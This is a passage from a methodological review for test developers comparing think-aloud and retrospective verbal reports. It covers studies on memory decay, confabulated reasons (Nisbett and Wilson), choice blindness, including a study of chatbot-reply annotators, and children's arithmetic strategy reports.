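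Ericsson and Simon predict this kind of blurring when people do several similar tasks in quick succession, since similar memories are hard to tell apart. Tests often consist of similar items, so a developer who waits until the end of a set of ten linear equations to ask for a report may hear how a student usually solves linear equations, which may not be how the student solved item 4.

Willis and McDonald did not check the reports against any other evidence of what people had thought, so it is unclear whether the additional explanations reflect better memory. They find it reassuring that only about 3% of everything people said showed forgetting or guesswork. But their category for forgetting contained only remarks in which people admitted that they could not remember or were unsure, so it would miss any step that someone had completely forgotten.

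Asking after each task also changed how people did the tasks. They took longer (an average of 144 seconds rather than 121), clicked more and made more than twice as many wrong turns, although they completed about as many tasks. In interviews afterwards, some said they had tried to remember what they were doing because they would have to talk about it. Six said they had explored the website more, one of them to avoid having nothing to say. Three people noticed something in the video of one task that helped them with another. Similarly, a student who goes back over item 1 of a test with an interviewer may learn something that helps with item 2. Asking after each item therefore gives the test developer fresher reports but less reason to trust the scores on later items.

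The one experiment that compared several delays did not find the expected decline in reports after longer delays. In *Examination of the suitability of collecting in event cognitive processes*, Whitehead, Taylor and Polman (2015) had six experienced golfers think aloud before and after each shot over six holes. They interviewed each golfer ten minutes, 24 hours and 48 hours later, about two different holes each time. They then sorted the golfers' statements into themes, such as wind, choice of club or the risk of a shot, and measured how closely the interview themes matched those in the think-aloud record for the same shot. The match was 41% after ten minutes, 38% after a day and 40% after two days.

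Whitehead and colleagues see the low figures as a reason to prefer thinking aloud. But if forgetting were the main cause, the match should have fallen between ten minutes and two days, and it did not. The golfers may have done most of their forgetting in the first ten minutes, which would fit the large losses that Russo and colleagues found within seconds. Or they may have been asked for different things. While playing, they had to explain every thought they voiced. In the interviews they answered questions such as which club they had used and why, and whether anything in the environment had affected the shot. On the course they more often mentioned their score and their preparations for a shot, such as a practice swing or cleaning the ball, and none of the interview questions quoted in the article is about these.

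The study is also too small to rule out a moderate decline. Each interview covered different holes, so a change over time is hard to separate from a difference between holes. Two coders sorting the themes agreed on only 71% of a sample of the same material, so a match of about 40% looks less bad than it would if the coding were exact.

Delay may affect what people remember as well as how much. Whitehead and colleagues cite a study in which former students correctly recalled 89% of their high-school A grades but only 29% of their Ds. Reports on test items could be biased in a similar way, with people remembering the method that worked and forgetting the failed attempts before it. The answer sheet can't correct this because it shows only the final answer. A developer who wants to know about the failed attempts has to ask early, or keep the rough work and the session recording to compare with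 the report.

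## What each method brings out when they are compared

Researchers who compare concurrent and retrospective reports mostly count what each one contains. Some count statements, others sort them by type, and usability testers count the software faults that the reports help them find. These counts give a developer a fair idea of what to expect from each method, but they are weak evidence about whether the reports are accurate.

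### Steps on the way and remarks about the choice

In *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis*, Kuusela and Paul (2000) had people report their thinking either while making a decision or afterwards. The concurrent reports contained more segments, the short units into which researchers divide a recording, and revealed more about the steps between first seeing the problem and choosing. The retrospective reports contained more statements about the final choice.

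Memory could explain both results. People who have just chosen something still have the choice in mind but may have forgotten some of the steps before it, and Russo and colleagues found substantial forgetting or fabrication in retrospective reports on all four of their tasks. The request may also contribute, because people asked how they decided will naturally start from the decision and may go on to defend it. With a multiple-choice item, a developer can therefore expect to hear about rejected options mainly from people who think aloud. People who report afterwards will probably say more about the option they picked, and some of that will be justification.

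Van den Haak, de Jong and Schellens (2003) point out in *Retrospective vs. concurrent think-aloud protocols* that Kuusela and Paul did not show people a recording of what they had done. Kuusela and Paul's result therefore applies to unaided memory. Van den Haak and colleagues describe a 1983 experiment by Hoc and Leplat that suggests how much difference a recording can make. People put letters in order on a computer screen using a limited set of commands. They first gave an account from memory, then thought aloud while watching a replay of their steps. The accounts from memory had gaps and distortions, while those given during the replay were similar to concurrent reports.

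Even with a recording, people who report afterwards may leave out much of the routine work. Pathan, Murthy and Rajendran (2025), in *Identifying Cognitive and Metacognitive Processes Using Retrospective and Concurrent Think-Aloud Protocols*, studied 14 engineering students in India who used teaching software to estimate quantities such as the power of a racing car's motor. Four thought aloud. The other ten worked silently, then went through the recording with an interviewer, who asked questions such as "What were you thinking while watching the tutorial video?"

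The students who thought aloud made about 503 statements each, and 92% of these were about the task. The others made about 170 each, of which 57% were about the task. Students who thought aloud mentioned re-reading and paraphrasing the text. The others left this out and described the strategies they seemed to find important, such as interpreting a graph. Students who reported afterwards also explained their successes and failures about five times each, for instance by how hard they had tried, but nobody did this while thinking aloud.

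Pathan and colleagues' conclusion that retrospective reports capture more high-level reasoning holds only for its share of the talk. Among statements about carrying out the task, 53% of those made afterwards were about building a model of the problem, compared with 16% of those made while thinking aloud. But students made more of these modelling statements while thinking aloud, roughly 60 per student compared with 16 afterwards. The share was higher afterwards because those students left out most of the routine talk.

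The groups were not closely matched either. The researchers analysed the concurrent reports over two hours of work, while the silent sessions lasted 60 to 90 minutes, so some of the extra talk may reflect the extra time. With only four students thinking aloud, one talkative person could also shift the average considerably. But the recordings show when each kind of thinking occurred. Reflection on their own performance made up less than 2% of the students' coded statements in the first 50 minutes and 25% in the last ten. People who report afterwards probably could not reconstruct this sequence from memory.

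*Talk it out* (2025), published in *Applied Measurement in Education*, is the comparison closest to a test developer's situation. Ten biomedical students took a verbal test of the kind used to select applicants, five thinking aloud and five reporting afterwards. Those who thought aloud spoke more often and gave clearer reasons, while the others gave shorter and more fragmented answers. The think-aloud group also found their method easier and more natural, although researchers often assume that talking interferes with verbal tasks.

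Some of that extra talk was just reading the items aloud, which shows little about reasoning. The students who thought aloud also scored higher. They may have been stronger students to begin with, or talking may have helped them, but five people per group are too few to tell. Either explanation could also account for their clearer reasoning.

Not every comparison shows a difference. In *The differences between retrospective and concurrent protocols*, Gero and Tang (2001) found that designers' reports during and after the task gave very similar pictures of the design process. They argue that thinking aloud therefore does not interfere with designing. The result fits that conclusion, but a coding scheme made up of broad stages of design could also make reports that differed in detail look similar.

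### What a gaze replay adds

*Uncovering the problem-solving process* (van Gog, Paas and colleagues, 2005) compared three methods with 26 people who looked for faults in simulated electrical circuits on a computer. Each person thought aloud in one condition, reported afterwards without a replay in another, and in the third reported while watching a replay marked with their eye fixations, mouse movements and keystrokes. Because everyone used all three methods, differences in talkativeness between people mattered less than in the experiments with separate groups.

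The researchers counted four types of information: what people did, why they did it, how they did it, and metacognitive remarks, meaning comments on their own thinking, such as noticing that they were stuck. Compared with plain retrospective reports, thinking aloud produced more of every type except metacognitive remarks, and the gaze replay produced more of every type except reasons.

People gave more reasons while thinking aloud than afterwards, which is surprising because they had more time to explain themselves once they had finished. One explanation is that in troubleshooting, the reason for a step is often part of the work. Someone who thinks "the lamp is out, so I'll test the battery" has the reason in mind and can voice it without extra effort. Afterwards, the replay can show that they tested the battery but not what they suspected. Metacognitive remarks may be more common afterwards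 because people who are struggling tend to stop talking, whereas watching themselves hesitate reminds them that they were confused. These explanations fit Ericsson and Simon's theory, but the counts do not test them.

*Uncovering video-based learning processes* (2026) used the same three methods with 26 students. Each student watched three educational videos, one with each method, and the order was balanced across students. Students reported the most information about their learning when they rewatched a video with their own eye movements marked on it. This did not vary reliably with how much they said they already knew about the subject.

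Thinking aloud is difficult during videos because students have to talk over a narrator. Van Gog, Brand-Gruwel and colleagues, in *Uncovering cognitive processes*, name sound and heavy mental load as the main obstacles to concurrent reporting, so gaze replays had an advantage here that they may not have with a printed test item. The students also saw the video a second time during the replay, so a student who understood a diagram only then could easily report having understood it the first time.

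Usability studies show how much the cue affects the amount people say. *Concurrent or Retrospective Thinking Aloud in Usability Tests* (Hertzum, 2024) combined 29 studies containing 42 comparisons between thinking aloud during a task and reporting afterwards. Nine comparisons counted statements, and the results ranged from five times as many when people thought aloud during the task to four times as many when they reported afterwards. Four of the studies reported average numbers for both methods.

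| Study | Cue for the retrospective report | People in the study | Statements, thinking aloud | Statements, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDonald and colleagues | None | 10 | 156 | 31 |
| Ji and Rau | Chat history | 60 | 22 | 19 |
| Hyrskykari and colleagues | Video with eye movements | 8 | 66 | 267 |
| Yang and colleagues | Video with eye movements | 20 | 127 | 370 |

*Average number of statements, from Hertzum's review.*

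People said more afterwards only in the two studies that used a gaze replay. In the studies by Bowers and Snyder and by Ohnemus and Biers, people watched an ordinary video and said less than those who thought aloud. This agrees with the results for circuits and educational videos, though the two gaze studies had only 28 people in total. Hyrskykari and colleagues also invited people to "think aloud or comment", and so to give opinions as well as memories.

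### Similar faults, found by different routes

Usability testers care more about whether a method reveals faults than about how many statements it produces. Van den Haak and colleagues asked 40 communication students to do seven searches in a university's online library catalogue. Half thought aloud as they worked, while the others worked in silence and then commented on a video of their session. The researchers counted a problem whenever someone departed from the best way of doing a search or said something that indicated difficulty, such as doubt or annoyance.

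The two groups revealed almost the same number of problems, averaging 13.9 per person for thinking aloud and 13.6 for commenting afterwards, but the evidence for them differed. In the group that thought aloud, 6.7 problems per person were visible only in what people did, and 0.5 came only from what they said. In the group that commented afterwards, the figures were 4.0 and 4.5. Van den Haak and colleagues suggest that people who commented afterwards had time to mention further problems, while people who were still searching mostly talked about the trouble they were in.

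The researchers found 72 different problems, of which 31% appeared only when people thought aloud and 22% only when they commented afterwards. But most of the problems that only one method revealed affected very few people. Of all the occasions on which someone had a problem, 89% involved a problem that both methods revealed.

Thinking aloud also seems to have caused some of the trouble. The students who did it completed 2.6 of the seven searches on average, compared with 3.3 for those who worked in silence, and they had more visible difficulties. Van den Haak and colleagues attribute this to the double load of talking while doing hard searches, the last of which only one person in the study completed. Some students who struggle with a hard test item while thinking aloud might therefore have managed it in silence.

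Alhadreti and Mayhew (2018), in *Rethinking Thinking Aloud*, got a different result from a similar experiment. They gave 60 students seven tasks on another university's library website. Twenty thought aloud, twenty worked silently and then reported while watching a video of their session, and twenty did both. People who thought aloud revealed an average of 9.6 problems, compared with 6.4 for people who only reported afterwards. Thinking aloud had no detectable effect on how many tasks people completed. Nearly all the additional problems were minor, and the methods did not differ in the number of serious problems they revealed.

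The results of the two experiments differ most clearly on problems found only through what people said. Alhadreti and Mayhew found 2.7 of these per person with thinking aloud and 1.0 with reporting afterwards, while van den Haak and colleagues found far more with reporting afterwards than with thinking aloud. The instructions may explain part of the difference. Van den Haak and colleagues asked people to comment on the video, and people invited to comment may well start reviewing the catalogue. Alhadreti and Mayhew used Ericsson and Simon's stricter wording, gave people practice, and said nothing except to remind them to keep talking.

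Hertzum's review includes 14 comparisons of this kind, with 416 participants, and the average difference in the number of problems was close to zero. Some of the individual differences were large and they went in both directions, so a developer cannot conclude that the choice of method never matters. The review also found that thinking aloud made people slower, but it found no overall effect on how many tasks they completed.

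These results may not carry over fully to tests. Much of the evidence in the library experiments came from watching people click through a website, and van den Haak and colleagues note that the outcome could be different where there is less to see. Someone working on a multiple-choice item may do nothing visible until they mark an answer. A test developer then has to rely on what people say, so it matters more if they say little.

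### Why a longer report may not be more accurate

Suppose someone says "First. No, second" while solving the runner question. Afterwards they say, "I said first straight away. Then I must have noticed that the leader was still in front. It's a nasty little question." A researcher who counts statements would find three in the retrospective report and two in the concurrent one. Only the first retrospective statement is clearly a memory, and the recording confirms it. The second is an inference, as "must have" suggests, and the third is a comment on the item that the person may have thought of only after finishing.

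Sorting statements into categories removes some of the comments but not the inferences. If a person introduces an inference with "Then I noticed", a rater cannot tell it from a memory. A category for reasons has the same weakness, because people can use identical wording for a reason that guided them and one they have just thought of. The same doubt applies to the extra statements people make while watching a replay of their gaze.

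Concurrent reports can contain padding too. In the study by McDonald and colleagues, 53% of what people said while thinking aloud described what they were doing, as in "I write the name into this field", compared with 11% of what they said when reporting afterwards. Without these descriptions, the gap between the two methods shrinks from five to one to less than three to one. Whether to leave them out depends on the purpose. They are of little use to someone who has a video of the screen, but a student's "now I multiply both sides by three" may be what a test developer wants to hear.

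People left out a great deal when they reported afterwards, but McDonald and colleagues found inaccuracies, such as signs of forgetting, in only 2.4% of the retrospective statements when they compared them with the concurrent ones. This comparison can only check what people had said aloud the first time. If someone later makes up a reason for a step they took in silence, researchers cannot detect it from the concurrent recording.

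Hertzum concludes that people probably explain more and describe more problems when they report afterwards than when they think aloud. McDonald and colleagues found that the share of such statements rose from 14% to 44%, and Page and Rahimi found a rise from 29% to 50%, but these two studies had 22 people between them. Two others, with 68 people, found practically no difference, and the combined result is compatible with no effect. Even where people do explain more afterwards, they may be recovering reasons they had no time to voice, or coming up with reasons because someone is now listening.

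### Thinking aloud first, debriefing afterwards

Since the two methods tend to leave out different things, a developer may want to use both, as Ericsson and Simon recommended. Taylor and Dionne (2000), in *Accessing Problem-Solving Strategy Knowledge*, worked out guidelines for combining them. They collected 36 sets of reports from professors and students of biology and political science, who thought aloud while solving problems and then discussed in a debriefing how they had solved them.

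Together, the two reports gave a detailed account of the strategies people used. They also covered the knowledge behind the choice of a strategy, including when it applies, what the person believes about problems in general, and how they learned to work that way. For instance, a biologist might say in a debriefing that she always looks for a control group first because a supervisor once embarrassed her for forgetting one. She would be unlikely to say this while solving a problem, because she can look for the control group without thinking about her supervisor.

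Thinking aloud has to come before the debriefing. Someone who has just discussed the runner question knows its trap and probably its answer, so if they then thought aloud about it, they would be going over a solution they already had instead of solving it for the first time.

With several items, the developer also faces the trade-off from Willis and McDonald's experiment. Debriefing people after each item can change how they work on the next, while debriefing them at the end may lead them to confuse similar items. A recording can reduce this confusion because the interviewer can play back a pause or an unclear phrase and ask about it, but the wording of such questions brings other difficulties.

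A debriefing is most useful for interpreting a recording. A student who muttered "no, the other one" can point to the option they meant. They can also say how they understood a word in the item, though after several items they may understand the word better than they did at first.

It is much harder to confirm from a debriefing that the concurrent report was complete. If the account agrees with the recording, the person may only be repeating what they remember saying, as may have happened in Alberta. If they describe an additional step, they may have taken it silently or added it later. The recording is more useful for checking the debriefing than the debriefing is for checking the recording. If a student says they saw at once that the answer was "second" but they said "first" on the recording, the later account is wrong about that step. If the student had kept quiet until giving the answer,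 there would have been no evidence of the mistake.

Statements about general habits need particular care. The biologist who says she always looks for a control group may be right about her habits but not have looked for one on this problem. Taylor and Dionne believe the combined method made their data and their interpretation more reliable and valid. This is plausible for the interpretation, because a researcher with two accounts can rule out some misreadings. But both accounts come from the same person and the same memory, so they are not independent evidence.

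In Alhadreti and Mayhew's third group, a second report added few new problems. These 20 students thought aloud and then reported again while watching a muted video of their session. Of the 52 different problems they revealed, 25 emerged only while they thought aloud, 22 emerged both times and five, all minor, emerged only afterwards. The evaluator spent 2,383 minutes running and analysing these sessions, compared with 1,373 for the group that only thought aloud.

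Hertzum's review seems to overstate how productive the second report was. It lists a detection rate of 69% for reporting afterwards when people have already thought aloud, but this corresponds to 52 of the experiment's 75 problems, including those found in the first phase. The second reports alone revealed 27 problems, or 36%, fewer than the 33 revealed by the group that had worked in silence. Alhadreti and Mayhew suggest that people felt they had already said enough, or were tired. The two gaze studies in the table fit this, since people who had already thought aloud said less over the replay than people who had not, averaging 214 statements rather than 267 in one study and 311 rather than 370 in the other.

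If the second report is meant to explain problems that the first one revealed, counting new problems undervalues it. Alhadreti and Mayhew cite a study by McDonald and colleagues in which the second phase gave further insight into why people had difficulty and made certain decisions. If several students answer "first" to the runner question and say nothing else, a debriefing might show whether they misread it or reasoned badly, though their explanations would still be accounts given afterwards.

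Hertzum suggests that researchers could save time by skipping the parts of a session that gave people no trouble. This would be risky for test developers, because they need to question students who recognise an item or eliminate options by their wording, and these students may answer quickly, correctly and without any sign of difficulty.

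## Evidence that later accounts are reconstructed

Debriefings often consist mainly of asking students why they chose an answer, and nearly all of them can give a reason. Yet people have much less to say about other mental processes. Someone asked how they remembered their mother's maiden name can hardly say more than that it just came to them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people explain their own behaviour by working out a plausible reason, much as an onlooker would, rather than by remembering what influenced them.

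### Reasons for choosing between identical things

Nisbett and Wilson found their best-known evidence by accident, while running studies that looked like consumer surveys. They were trying, without success, to influence people's opinions of clothes through smell. In one study, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. The four pairs were identical, but people preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked whether it could have mattered, virtually everyone said no. Nisbett and Wilson guessed that people had followed the shopper's habit of looking at everything before choosing, which favours whatever comes last.

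Since the pairs were identical, the knit or the weave can't explain why people chose the right-hand pair so often. But this result applies only to the group as a whole. About a quarter of the people would have picked that pair even without an effect of position, and nobody can tell which ones.

In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some chosen to make a particular answer more likely later. For example, the researchers expected students who had learned "ocean-moon" to think of Tide when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the word pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. When the students explained their answers immediately afterwards, they almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all could still recall them. They gave reasons such as "My mother uses Tide". In the same way, a word in item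 3 of a test may bring the answer to item 9 to mind, and a student who explains that answer will probably talk about the subject matter and not about item 3.

People also say they were influenced by things that made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out did not measurably change how strongly the passage affected them, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the effect. A student who says a diagram helped may be making the same mistake.

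Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in these studies. They had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would matter were no better than the participants' accounts. People may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The researchers' cue may also have been only a small part of the cause. Half of the students who said "Tide" after learning the word pair would probably have said it anyway, so some of those who named their mother's detergent may have been right.

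### What an onlooker could have said

Nisbett and Bellows compared people's accounts of themselves with the guesses of onlookers. They had women read a long file about an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre, and varied five facts, such as whether the applicant had an excellent academic record and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her on four points and said how much each fact had influenced each rating. The onlookers never saw the file and only said how a fact of that kind would influence their opinion of someone.

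| Rating | Agreement between readers' accounts and onlookers' guesses | Agreement between readers' accounts and actual influences |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| How much they liked her | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

*Correlations in the experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.*

The readers explained their ratings in much the same way as the onlookers, who had read nothing. The readers were right about what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but so were the onlookers (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that everyone in a culture learns what should count as a sign of intelligence. Fewer people know that we tend to rate someone more favourably if we expect to meet them.

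Each of these correlations is a rough measure because it rests on only five pairs of averages, one for each fact. It also cannot show whether any one reader was right about herself. Critics who reanalysed the experiment concluded that the readers had some access to what had influenced them.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded from this work that a correct report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an onlooker who knows the situation in outline. By that standard, many reports on test items are weak evidence of awareness. A student who has just multiplied 24 by 36 may say, "I multiplied by four, then by twenty, and added," but anyone who went to school could have guessed this. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report accurately wherever they have learned explicit rules, as stockbrokers learn how much weight to give a company's earnings, because they only need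 to repeat the rule. Students who rebuild a column addition from the numbers in front of them are also repeating a rule they learned.

The rule cannot prove that a report did not come from memory, because a respondent who remembers and an onlooker who guesses may give the same account. But a developer can use the rule to decide which statements to value. No onlooker would guess "I nearly put first, because I thought of a race I once ran," so if that statement is true, it probably came from memory.

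### Ideas that dawn on people

For evidence on problem solving, Nisbett and Wilson relied on work that Maier published in 1931. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. People easily found solutions such as lengthening one with an extension cord, but each time Maier asked for another way. When someone had been stuck for several minutes, he walked past and casually set one of the cords swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, the person tied a weight to a cord, swung it like a pendulum and caught it while holding the other.

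Maier immediately asked people how they had thought of the solution. They gave answers such as "It just dawned on me", and a psychology professor described a mental image of monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the real hint, the moving cord, and they may not have been remembering its effect either. Maier had established that another hint, twirling a weight on a cord, did not help anyone. Some people saw this useless hint before the real one, and all of them said that it had helped and that the moving cord had played no part. Twirling a weight looks more like the solution, so it makes a more plausible explanation.

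This experiment is directly relevant to test items that people solve by sudden insight. A student may be able to report when they realised that the leader was still in front, but their account of what prompted the thought is much less reliable. A developer who wants to know whether an arrow in a diagram gives the solution away would learn more by removing the arrow for half the students than by asking about it. Nisbett and Wilson warn, though, that Maier used only one type of problem, a spatial one, which people may find especially hard to put into words.

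### Defending a choice one did not make

Nisbett and Wilson could show that the reasons people gave did not account for the choices of the group, but they could rarely show that a particular person was wrong about their own reasons. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to do this in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) describe the method as a continuation of this earlier work and complain that no research programme had taken up Nisbett and Wilson's widely cited article.

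The experimenter held up photographs of two women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down and slid one across the table for the participant to pick up. On some trials, the experimenter had hidden a second card with the opposite face behind each photograph, and slid over the hidden card while covering the chosen photograph with a sleeve. About two seconds after last seeing the faces, the participant was holding a picture of the woman they had rejected and had to explain why they had chosen her.

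Each of the 120 participants saw 15 pairs of faces, three of them with a swap. After the researchers excluded two people who saw through badly performed tricks, 354 swaps remained. Participants noticed 46 of these (13%) at the time. Afterwards, the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions, told participants about the trick and let them pick out any photographs they suspected. Even counting what came to light this way, participants had noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. They noticed more swaps when they could study the faces for as long as they liked than when they had two or five seconds, but they did no better when the two faces looked very different.

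Some of the reasons could apply only to the face in the participant's hand, as when someone who had chosen a blonde talked about dark hair. These reasons were certainly fabricated. Others could apply only to the original face, as when someone praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were holding. These participants had kept some memory of their real choice and reported it without noticing that it did not fit. Many reasons were general enough to apply to either face.

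Johansson and colleagues also collected reasons for choices they had not tampered with. Raters found these as confident, detailed and emotional as the reasons for swapped choices. This raises the possibility that people also make up their reasons when nobody is tricking them. But the reasons were very short, averaging 33 characters for ordinary choices and 38 for swapped ones, and a difference would be hard to detect in six or seven words. True and invented reasons can also sound alike even if people produce them in different ways.

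When the researchers described such an experiment as a hypothetical case to the people who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted the swap. So a developer should not take a student's certainty about their own account as evidence that it is accurate.

### Justifications for swapped texts

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted the trick to written material, which makes the result somewhat easier to relate to test items. Companies that build chatbots often employ annotators, who read two replies to the same message and choose the better one. The companies then use these choices to train the chatbot. Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and each chose between replies in 20 pairs. After some of the choices, participants saw a new page with only the reply they had selected and had to justify the selection in writing. On four of the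 20 trials, the page instead showed the reply they had rejected, under a heading that labelled it as the one they had selected.

The annotators objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 annotators objected to none of their four swaps. One annotator had chosen a reply explaining why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other reply, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the annotator praised it for being "specific and accurate". Wu then had all 200 justifications sorted by which reply they matched.

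| What the justification matched | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply the person had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" |
| The swapped reply on the page | 42 | 21% | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| Neither in particular | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |
| None, because the person noticed the swap | 18 | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |

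*Justifications after a swap, from Wu.*

Among the justifications that clearly matched one of the two replies, more matched the person's real choice than the reply on the page. Wu treats the matches with the real choice as a sign of implicit memory in people who could not say that anything was wrong. A simpler explanation is that they remembered why they had made their choice and typed that reason without rereading the page. Their accounts would then have been inattentive but accurate. Either way, only 42 of the 200 justifications were clear cases of people defending the wrong reply by citing its content. Language models sorted the justifications, with manual checks, and Wu grants that people should independently check a sample.

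The figure of 91% is also based only on objections. Nine people who had never objected described the swap in a questionnaire at the end. They may have noticed it earlier and chosen not to argue with the website that was paying them, or they may have worked it out only when the questionnaire made them think about it. Many of the choices were probably also weak, which would have left the annotators few thoughts to remember about them. They agreed with the existing ratings of the same pairs only 56% of the time, little better than chance.

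### Recalling thoughts and giving reasons

Ericsson and Simon replied to Nisbett and Wilson that the experiments had asked people for reasons rather than asking them to recall their thoughts. A shopper can answer "Why this pair?" by looking at the stockings in front of her, without consulting her memory. On Ericsson and Simon's theory, she could not have reported the effect of position, because position may never have entered her short-term memory as a consideration.

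If a participant in the stockings experiment says that the last pair felt smoother, she may be reporting her thoughts correctly. She may have thought so because she came to that pair last, and her report would then be right about what she thought but wrong about why she chose. The experiment cannot show whether she had this thought at the time or came up with it for the interviewer, because nobody recorded what people were thinking while they chose.

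Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to and can often describe the intermediate results of their thinking. They did not doubt that Maier's professor had pictured monkeys, but they denied that this image was the process that solved the problem. For Ericsson and Simon, such an image is what a verbal report should contain. So the two sides disagree more about how much these reports explain than about what people can report.

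A test developer needs to know both what students thought and what influenced them. It is reasonable to ask students whether they reread the question, tried an option or drew a line on the diagram, because they attend to much of this as they do it. But they may never have noticed that they picked an option because of its place in the list or because an earlier item suggested it. A better way to detect such influences is to change the order of the options or items and see whether the answers change.

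Asking "why" raises a further problem when the item has a right answer. Suppose an interviewer asks someone why they answered "second" to the runner question, and they reply, "Because the leader is still ahead of you." This explains why the answer is correct, but someone who had simply remembered the puzzle could say it too. They would not be misremembering, since they may not have realized that the interviewer was asking about their memory. "What went through your mind before you answered?" is harder to misunderstand in this way. Someone who already knew the puzzle could reply that they had seen it before.

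Ericsson and Simon's reply explains why the reasons people give can be wrong, but it does not show that people are accurate when they report only what they did. Testing that requires evidence from tasks in which researchers can check the report against something else.

### Children's reports on their sums

Robert Siegler, who studied how children learn arithmetic, found such a check in the time they take to answer. To add 3 + 9, a young child may know the answer, count up from one, or count on from nine ("ten, eleven, twelve"). A child who counts on from the larger number should take longer as the smaller number increases, because there is more to count, while a child who knows the answer doesn't need to count.

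Earlier researchers had concluded from average solution times that children generally add by counting on from the larger number. In a study published in 1987, Siegler asked children from kindergarten to second grade, immediately after each answer, how they had solved the problem. They reported counting on in only 36% of cases. The size of the smaller number predicted solution times well for the problems on which they reported counting on and poorly for the others, showing that the earlier averages had combined several methods.

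This is good evidence that the children's reports contained real information. The children did not know what pattern of times would fit their reports, and an onlooker who knew only how children generally add would have repeated the earlier researchers' mistake. The reports therefore seem to pass Nisbett and Wilson's test. It probably helped that, unlike in the accounts of the stockings, the children said what they had done, did so within moments of doing it, and chose among a handful of methods that feel quite different from one another.

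A child can use a method without reporting it. Siegler and Stern (1998) gave second-graders problems such as 18 + 24 − 24, where one can skip the arithmetic and answer 18. Many children began to answer too quickly to have done the sums, while still saying that they had added and subtracted. They reported the shortcut only later. Their earlier reports were prompt and concerned what they had done, but described the usual method for such a problem, as Nisbett and Wilson would have predicted. When an item rewards a shortcut, developers should therefore check response times as well as reports.

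Kirk and Ashcraft (2001) had adults solve simple arithmetic problems after instructions that favoured either remembering the answers or working them out, and the adults' reports of how they solved the problems leaned the same way. An interviewer who says, "I'm interested in the steps you take," might therefore hear about more steps than the person took. People can solve 6 × 7 either way, so either account sounds reasonable, and the instructions may determine which one they give when they are unsure.

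The instructions may also change how people solve the problems, in which case the reports would be accurate and the method reactive. A related experiment makes this a serious possibility. Smith-Chant and LeFevre (2003), in *Doing as they are told and telling it like it is*, had 64 adults multiply single digits, sometimes under instructions to be fast and sometimes under instructions to be accurate. Half of them also reported how they had solved the problems. These requests most influenced people who were less fluent at arithmetic. This makes sense if fluent people know nearly all the answers, while less fluent people often have to choose between trying to remember and calculating. In a test interview, the interviewer would then be most likely to change the methods of the weaker students.

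Methods for identifying how a person solved a problem without asking them have problems too. Thevenot and colleagues proposed testing people's memory of a problem after they had solved it, on the theory that people remember the problem better if they retrieved the answer than if they calculated it. In a doctoral thesis, Metcalfe (2010) showed that switching from arithmetic to a memory task distorted the results. The measure was also insensitive to at least one factor known to affect how people solve such problems. For now, an immediate report combined with solution times is probably better evidence.

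### Guided recall of a swapped choice

A better question might help people recall a choice if they still have the memory but don't consult it, but no interviewer can bring back a memory lost within seconds. Petitmengin and colleagues tested this in 2013 by repeating the experiment with the faces. For some of the choices, a trained interviewer helped people describe in detail how they had chosen, without asking them to justify the choice. With this help, they detected about 80% of the swaps, far more than people usually do.

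The result suggests that people in the original experiment still had usable memories of their choices and made up reasons partly because the question did not prompt them to recall those memories. Nisbett and Wilson had already written that their studies did not rule out accurate reports from people alerted to pay attention to their thinking and coached in describing it.

But the guidance may also have improved people's memory of their choices, by making them dwell on a face they would normally have forgotten. And noticing a swap shows only that people know which face they chose; they could still be wrong about what had attracted them to it.

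### From swapped preferences to solved problems

According to *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, many people fail to notice that someone has altered their stated preferences, even when researchers account for attention and engagement with the task. A preference between two strangers' faces rests on little that one could check. People notice more when they have a view before the experiment starts. Wu reports from earlier work that when an experimenter reverses people's answers to moral questions, they detect between a third and a half of the swaps.

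People have still more means of detecting a swapped answer to a problem they have solved, because they can work it out again. If someone calculates that 17 times 45 is 765 and an interviewer hands back a sheet with 675 on it, the person can redo the multiplication and object without remembering the first calculation. Failing to notice the swap would be just as hard to interpret, since a weak student might defend 675 by making a new mistake. Swaps are therefore a poor test of memory for problems with a definite solution, and the low detection rates for faces provide little evidence about how well students remember solving an equation.

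Choice blindness matters more for items on which the student has no method. A student who hesitates between options B and C and picks one at random is much like someone choosing between two faces. If the interviewer then asks, "Why C?", the student can find something to say in favour of C, and the developer may record a guess as reasoning. The same applies to opinion questionnaires and to tasks in which people judge which of two essays is better. The position effect found in the stockings experiment is also most likely to appear in these cases, because nothing in the item settles the choice.

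A slip of the pen could accidentally create the same situation as the card trick. A student who works out the right answer but marks the wrong box may defend the marked answer when asked to explain it. An interviewer who shows students their answer sheets should first ask them which answer they meant to give.

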